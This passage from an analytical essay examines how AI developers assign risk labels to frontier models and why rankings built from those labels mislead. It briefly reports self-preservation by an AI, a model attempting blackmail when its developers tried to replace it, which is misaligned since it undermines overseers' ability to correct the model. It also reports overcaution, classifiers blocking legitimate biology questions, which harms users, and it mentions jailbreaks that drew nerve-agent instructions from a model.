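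A company whose safeguards are not ready has a reason to delay the label. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI committed to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. If that wording still applied in August 2026, declaring Astra Critical on 7 August could have stopped all work on the model. OpenAI instead paused only part of the work, and it declared the model Critical four days after restarting a large training run under new security requirements.

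This timing is equally consistent with OpenAI waiting for its safeguards and with it waiting for test results, which it was also collecting in those weeks. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to know when the Safety Advisory Group reached its conclusion and when the safeguards passed their tests. If the conclusion regularly came just after the safeguards were ready, waiting for safeguards would be the better explanation.

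It is also unclear why OpenAI rated o3 below High in April 2025. The rating would have been the same whether OpenAI thought the model was less dangerous, hadn't finished the stronger safeguards, or didn't want to pay for them yet.

Readiness may also explain why some labels no longer exist. Anthropic dropped its plans for ASL-4 partly because one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards required for the highest levels. A company trying to avoid an expensive commitment would have done the same. Anthropic also argues in its current policy that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This argument is serious, but it would also be convenient for a company under commercial pressure.

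### The marketing charge

A high label can benefit the company that applies it. It attracts attention and makes the company look responsible, as when Teran praised OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards. It may also influence policy, as Anthropic once hoped. And the company gets practice running strong safeguards before it badly needs them.

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that danger warnings help to sell AI. He reasons that companies with enormous valuations need to be selling enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. Anthropic and OpenAI were both considering stock market listings at the time. Serazio was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and insisted that the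 warnings were not a marketing stunt. Serazio accepts that the risks can be real, but thinks a sincere warning can still work as an advertisement, whether or not anyone intends it to.

Some of the publicity fits this account. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a July commercial in which Anthropic itself brought up the danger of AI. Sam Altman also described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model to hit High in cybersecurity, which was more definite than OpenAI's system card. The wording of the labels fits less well. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company wasn't claiming to know that Opus 4 was risky, and a company that wanted to sell danger would be unlikely to say that.

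Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the idea that companies invented the danger to raise their value. He points out that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. Former employees have also given up money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him about $2 million in shares. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the risk in 2013, years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

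This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it doesn't fully rebut Serazio's argument, which doesn't depend on insincerity. It also doesn't show why a company gave a particular model a particular label, because someone can sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone and still choose to announce a new safety level in the week of a product launch.

Investors disagree about whether Amodei's warnings are good for business. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* mentions a report that some Anthropic investors wanted him to tone them down, while another investor considered them credible and thought few others in the industry could speak as candidly.

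### What a label costs

A better reply to the marketing charge, at least for labels, is that they place heavy demands on the company. A label under Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework brings classifiers, security work and sometimes delay, as Astra showed, while a chief executive can warn about extinction in an interview with almost no consequences for the company.

Customers notice refusals of legitimate work more than any other drawback. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to an older, less capable model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the excessive blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped halfway through a task. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to depend less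 on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

Even an accurate filter blocks many harmless questions, because very few people who ask about biology want a weapon. Suppose, for illustration, that one question in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a filter catches 99 percent of dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others. Out of 10,000 questions, it will block about one dangerous question and 100 harmless ones. A company can reduce the harmless blocks by making the filter less sensitive, but the filter will then usually miss more dangerous questions.

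In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules its classifiers apply. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85 percent. Constantin notes that work such as virology and toxicology remained restricted. Anthropic still said its tests had found that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, so it had not become less worried about the model.

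Losing customers would explain the change, but so would a plan to start strict and make safeguards more precise with practice. Anthropic told Axios in June, before the change, that this was its plan. That somewhat favours the second explanation, but even if the plan was sincere, customer complaints could have sped it up.

Withholding Mythos Preview from the public both cost Anthropic money and brought it publicity, and the two can be hard to separate. Anthropic gave up sales to the public. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that it also gave its partners $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security. But the credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, and the partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, which any AI company would like as customers. The decision also drew a great deal of attention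 to a model that most people couldn't use. The public record doesn't establish whether Anthropic would have done the same without that attention.

The costs of labeling a model as risky are good evidence that labels aren't only marketing, because companies had cheaper ways to market their models, though publicity may still have played a part. These costs also give companies a reason to label late. That motive is harder to detect, because a company that avoids a label usually has nothing to announce.

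### When competitors don't follow

Safeguards are harder to justify commercially if customers can get the same abilities elsewhere without them. Several developers have written this possibility into their frameworks.

OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It attaches three conditions:

- the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
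- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change;
- its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

The clause applies to the safeguards, not the rating. If OpenAI used it, the model would still be rated High, but a High rating would mean weaker safeguards than before.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar exception, with a promise to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Its current policy instead commits the company to strict standards only in certain competitive situations. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic will delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead, or when all its close competitors can show that they have contained the risk. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

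These commitments don't cover a close race against a rival with poor safeguards, when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't promise to. However, if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it.

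At Meta, competitors can affect whether a model reaches a threshold. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If two developers finish equally capable models a month apart and the first makes its model freely available, the second model no longer enables anything unique. Under a rule like Meta's, it may therefore fall below the threshold just because it came second. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided this problem in their 2025 biology thresholds by comparing models with the tools available in a fixed year.

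Stelling and colleagues warn that thresholds and safeguards that depend on what competitors do could lower standards across the industry, as each company adjusts to the others. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum's counterargument that a company with fixed thresholds could be at a disadvantage if less careful competitors go ahead. Both effects are plausible, and a company that keeps its promises when others don't may lose customers who would have benefited from its safeguards.

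### How law changes the choice

Until recently, a company that ignored its own framework mainly risked its reputation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage the risks of models used only inside the company. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act will also require published frameworks from January 2027, and Illinois adds independent audits from 2028.

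These laws make it riskier for a company to apply a label and then neglect the safeguards it requires. They may also make companies more reluctant to apply the label, because each company chooses its own thresholds and can be penalised for breaking the promises attached to them. A company that promises stronger safeguards for any model scoring above 50 percent on a certain test has an obligation that anyone can check when a model scores 51, while a company that promises them for any model giving "meaningful help" can argue about what is meaningful.

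The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53. OpenAI denied it, partly on the grounds that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. A clear rule would have left much less room for that argument, although a court or regulator could interpret ambiguous wording against the company that wrote it.

It is harder to show that the laws have made thresholds vaguer. Stelling and colleagues found that two companies weakened their wording in 2025. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as substantially accelerating AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, and later replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates". It had also promised to update its safety cases, but the revised version says only that it may. xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework. These revisions came in August and September 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The companies may have anticipated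 the law, or found that their earlier wording didn't work. Neither published a change log explaining its reasons, so outsiders can't tell.

Anthropic has since made at least one threshold more precise. In July 2026, with SB 53 in force, it published a definition of automated AI research with two numerical tests. A model meets the definition if it replaces all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if it contributes to a doubling in the pace of AI progress. This is evidence against a simple rule that legal duties make companies vague. However, Anthropic handles legal requirements that go beyond its policy in separate documents, and it doesn't use the statutory definition of catastrophic risk in the policy. It may therefore be freer to write a precise policy than a company that uses one document for both purposes.

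Authorities can instead specify what a framework must contain. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which commits them to submitting frameworks that meet specified criteria. A company gains less from vague wording if a regulator can reject it.

An auditor can check whether a company ran its tests, kept its safeguards on and had the right people approve the release. Such a check might have caught that Anthropic left filters off for eleven months of contractor chats. But if a threshold depends on whether help is "significant", an auditor has no fixed standard for deciding that the company chose the wrong label. Anthropic already commissions an outside review roughly once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether it reached the right conclusions.

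### How much the frameworks commit companies to

In a study for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from established practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern that process. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

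They concluded that the commitments were often too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do, or to check afterwards whether it had kept its word. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, but ten scored at least 50 percent on explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. A reader can therefore often find out who will make the decision and what steps they will follow, but not how much danger the company would tolerate.

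These grades assess companies' written frameworks, and a company may be more careful in practice than its framework suggests, or may ignore it. The grading also involved judgement, and Stelling and colleagues scored the presence of a commitment more than its quality. Anthropic replaced its policy while they were working, so its score reflects commitments that it has partly withdrawn.

The field's youth explains only part of the low scores. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The remaining vagueness is partly a choice. It may be a reasonable one, since a company that sets a precise threshold too early can end up committed to a bad test, as Anthropic found when its quick biology tests stopped being informative. But vagueness also gives the company more freedom to decide when a label applies, and makes it harder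 for outsiders to know whether that decision was based on caution, cost or convenience.

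## How rankings built from labels go wrong

Readers who can't tell why a company applied a label may mistake it for a test result. Several news reports and comparisons contain this mistake, though their inferences differ.

The day after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, Nolan (2025) wrote in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* that the High classification meant the model could give novices meaningful help. OpenAI defines High as this ability, but it had only decided to treat the model as High, which does not show that the model has the ability. Nolan reports this decision later in the article and quotes Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who could not "say for sure" that the model could help a novice do severe harm. Barak had also written that "the risk is very real", so the stronger reading came partly from OpenAI's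 own staff.

Semafor's headline, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), turned a label for what the model could do into a claim about how likely an attack was, though the article said only that the model "might" raise the risk. OpenAI's High label describes ability before safeguards, and OpenAI had added safeguards because of the label. *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, from the newsletter Transformer, was more careful. It warns of a serious risk if companies don't apply safeguards, quotes OpenAI's caveat in full, and mentions that the agent did no better than o3 on some tests.

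Two months earlier, Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) had described Claude Opus 4 as Level 3 on a four-point scale, "meaning it poses 'significantly higher risk.'" This treats a set of safeguards as a score for the model. Axios did connect the level with weapons, but Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* attributes ASL-3 to the model's "concerning behavior", which was unrelated to the weapons threshold behind the label.

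### Missing labels and misleading dates

A model may lack a label because its developer tested it and ruled out the dangerous ability, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 4. But the developer may also have no threshold for that danger, like Anthropic in cybersecurity, or may not use levels at all, like xAI. Some developers have no framework. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, listed DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as having published none.

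A ranking by label would put models with no label at the bottom, next to chatbots that can barely write a working program. Yet recent unlabeled open models from DeepSeek and Z.ai were only months behind closed ones in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests. Grok 4 had no label either, and Transformer reported that testers had got it to give detailed instructions for making two nerve agents. That is evidence about Grok's safeguards more than its ability, but it is still a reason not to assume that an unlabeled model is safe.

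A label's date is a poor guide to when an ability appeared. Anthropic and OpenAI first applied their biology labels eight weeks apart, in May and July 2025, so a timeline of labels would date a dangerous ability at both companies to that summer. But test scores had been rising for much longer. On SecureBio's virology test, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet already ranked in the 75th percentile of expert virologists, seven months before Anthropic first used ASL-3.

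Such scores also can't show when a model crossed a threshold, because a company can apply a precautionary label after the ability appears, before it appears, or to a model that never has it.

### Safeguards mistaken for danger

eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* explains that Anthropic put security measures in place for Opus 4 "given the model's higher risk". Anthropic's actual reason was that it couldn't rule a capability out. Even if Opus 4 was more capable than its unlabelled rivals, the public version with its new classifiers may have been harder to misuse than theirs.

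The same confusion was still appearing in November 2026, when the Chinese business news outlet Yicai described OpenAI's Critical label for GPT-6 Cyber as a rating of the model's cybersecurity risk (*OpenAI推出GPT-6 Cyber，其网络安全评级为“关键”级*, 2026). OpenAI designed GPT-6 Cyber to find and exploit security flaws, and gave it only to a small group of vetted customers. GPT-6 Astra has the same label but went on general release.

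Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a way to keep ability and access apart. For each kind of attack, they estimate

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success.

Anterola and colleagues then multiply the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers and lower for restricted access. It can be above 1 for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards. They also subtract the harm that attackers would do without AI, but the following example omits this step.

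Suppose that attackers make 100 attempts a year with a strong model, 10 percent succeed, and each success does 5 units of harm. That comes to 50 units. If the developer restricts the model to vetted customers and the factor is 0.1, the expected harm falls to 5. With a weaker model, only 4 percent of attempts succeed, which comes to 20 units, but its developer publishes the weights and the factor is 2, so the total is 40. The weaker model does eight times as much harm, although the stronger one is more likely to have a label. (All these numbers are invented, and Anterola and colleagues describe their own estimates as illustrative too.)

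Tests of safeguards can also rank models very differently than their labels do. The security company Gray Swan tries the same kinds of jailbreak on 54 models. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons would succeed at 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. By this measure, Astra was about four times as hard to misuse, even though it has OpenAI's High label for biology and chemistry.

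*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a comparison that scores models on both capability and safety, found a similar pattern across whole model families. GPT and Claude models, which have most of the labels, stayed at low risk in every area over the year it covers. Biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan models.

### One ladder for every company

Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, has a table of company policies. Its "Current Deployment Level" row lists ASL-2 and ASL-3 for Anthropic's models next to "Below High" for OpenAI's. The row accurately records what the companies announced, but the layout could lead readers to place ASL-3 above "Below High" on a single scale of danger.

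Companies use the same word to mean different things. According to the Future of Life Institute's table comparing frameworks, in July 2025 Meta's "high" meant that the company should not release the model, and its "critical" meant that it should stop developing it. OpenAI releases High models with safeguards, and it released GPT-6 Astra, which it designated Critical. Someone who merged the two scales would conclude that Meta would have stopped developing Astra, without any evidence of how Astra would fare against Meta's criteria.

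In cybersecurity, Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm. But OpenAI defines its level by what a model can do, and Google DeepMind defines its threshold by how much additional harm to expect, so a model could meet the first and not the second. They found no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level at either Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

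### The penalty for testing and disclosure

A company that tests more has more chances to find something worrying. Suppose a model is safely below its threshold and each test independently has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm. With four tests, the number Epoch AI counted for o3, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 34 percent (1 − 0.9⁴). With ten, the number it counted for Opus 4, the chance is about 65 percent. If the company labels its model whenever it can't explain an alarm away, more thorough testing will produce more labels. A sensible company would weigh the results together, which reduces this effect but probably doesn't remove it.

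Disclosure counts against a company in a similar way. Reporters learned about Opus 4's blackmail attempts from a system card of about 120 pages that Anthropic published. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, so nobody could write the same kind of story about xAI's own tests.

A ranking by label would make Anthropic and OpenAI look like the most dangerous developers. The Future of Life Institute's index ranks them first and second for safety, with grades of C+ and C, while xAI is seventh of nine with an F. Developers that test more and are more open about it score better on the index but look worse in a ranking by label, and neither ranking measures what the models can do.

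### Credit for the label itself

People who approve of caution sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat a label as an achievement. Teran, for example, lists the High label on ChatGPT agent among the best practices that other developers should copy. The precaution may well deserve praise, but if labels alone earned credit, a company could improve its standing by labelling a harmless model, while a company that did the expensive work of ruling out a danger would get no credit.

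Scorecards are exposed to this problem because they depend on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute's index doesn't award points directly for labels. Seven experts use the institute's evidence sheets to grade companies on 37 indicators, including outside testing. But those sheets can repeat a company's verdict unchecked. The institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), for example, repeats Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the company's thresholds. The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also warns that the scores "are not certifications" of how safely individual models perform.

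Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard but kept the same label, so anyone who gave the company credit for activating ASL-3 should also have checked which version it activated.

### Six models ranked twice

An invented example shows how much a ranking by label can differ from a ranking by ability. Three companies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each have two models, and all six take the same test under the same conditions. Ash is cautious and labels any model that scores at least 30. Birch labels any model that scores at least 60. Cedar has no framework, so it labels neither of its models. Real companies weigh many results, so the score here stands for everything a company knows about a model.

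| Model | Test score | Label | Label if Birch lowers its cut-off to 40 | Label if Ash raises its cut-off to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar 2 | 70 | No | No | No |
| Birch 2 | 65 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Birch 1 | 50 | No | Yes | No |
| Ash 2 | 45 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cedar 1 | 40 | No | No | No |
| Ash 1 | 35 | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Pairs that the labels rank** | | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| **Pairs in reverse order** | | 6 | 5 | 1 |

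Six models make 15 pairs. At the original cut-offs, six pairs are ties, because both models have a label or neither does. In the other nine, the labelled model ranks above the unlabelled one, but in six of those the unlabelled model has the higher score. Tossing a coin for each of the nine pairs would get 4.5 wrong on average. Ash 1 has the lowest score but ranks above Birch 1, Cedar 1 and Cedar 2. Ash 2 ranks above the higher-scoring Birch 1 and Cedar 2, and Birch 2 ranks above the higher-scoring Cedar 2.

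Now suppose Birch lowers its cut-off to 40, perhaps because it has already paid for safeguards for Birch 2. Birch 1 then moves into the "dangerous" group, though its score is still 50, and five of eight pairs are in reverse order.

If Ash raises its cut-off to 60 instead, both of its models lose their labels. Ash goes from looking like the most dangerous company to looking as safe as Cedar, just by becoming less careful. The ranking also improves, with only one of five pairs reversed, because Ash and Birch now apply the same cut-off. Cedar 2, the most capable model, has no label in any version.

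### What labels are good for

Every reversed pair in the example involves two different companies. Birch's own models can't be in the wrong order as long as Birch applies one cut-off to both. A change of label within one company can therefore be evidence of a difference in capability, if the company uses one version of its framework and treats doubt the same way each time. OpenAI's move from High for GPT-5.6 Sol to Critical for GPT-6 Astra is the best example, since outside tests also found a large difference. But OpenAI did not treat doubt the same way for o3 and gpt-5-thinking.

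Labels are also useful to customers. In May 2025, a biologist choosing between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 could tell from the ASL-3 label that Opus 4 came with extra classifiers, which might block some legitimate questions. The label was useful for this whether or not Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. A label also gives outsiders something to hold the company to, as the Midas Project tried to do with OpenAI.

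### What a comparison should record

A sound comparison would keep the label but add four things for each model: the basis of the decision, the version of the framework, the date, and a result from a test that other companies' models have also taken. The basis can be that the company found the model above the threshold, could not rule this out, ruled it out, or did not assess it. For biology in 2025, some of the entries would look like this:

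| Model | Label | Basis | Framework | Date | Full Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Below High | Judged below, but "on the cusp" | OpenAI, version 2 | April 2025 | 42.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | High | Not ruled out | OpenAI, version 2 | August 2025 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | ASL-2 | Ruled out | Anthropic, version 2.2 | May 2025 | No figure published |
| Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 | Not ruled out | Anthropic, version 2.2 | May 2025 | No figure published |
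| Grok 4 | None | Not assessed against a level | xAI, August 2025 | August 2025 | Text questions only |

o3 and gpt-5-thinking have different labels, but the rest of their entries are almost the same. o3 also doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories, because OpenAI judged it to be below High without publishing a convincing case that it had ruled the ability out. A comparison should note such cases instead of forcing them into a category. "Found above" doesn't appear in the table at all. In cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra would have that entry, with its result on the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network as the common test.

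The version matters because companies change thresholds without renaming them. Anthropic updated two of its thresholds between its February and August 2026 Risk Reports. The baseline can change too. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that some companies had started to measure their models' risk against what competitors' models already make possible.

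SecureBio's dashboard is the obvious source for the common test in biology. It has individual scores and a combined Bio Capabilities Index, which depends less on any one test. That helps because models have quickly reached near-perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, according to Epoch AI, and a test that every model passes can't rank them. The record should also state how the testers counted refusals, since this can change a score considerably.

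Safeguard results belong in a separate column from capability results. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A model that knows no virology could score very well on it, so the index cannot replace a capability test. Together, the two columns come closer to showing risk than either alone, but combining them into one number requires estimates of how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. Anterola and colleagues tried this for cyberattacks, but found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support even a common minimum threshold.
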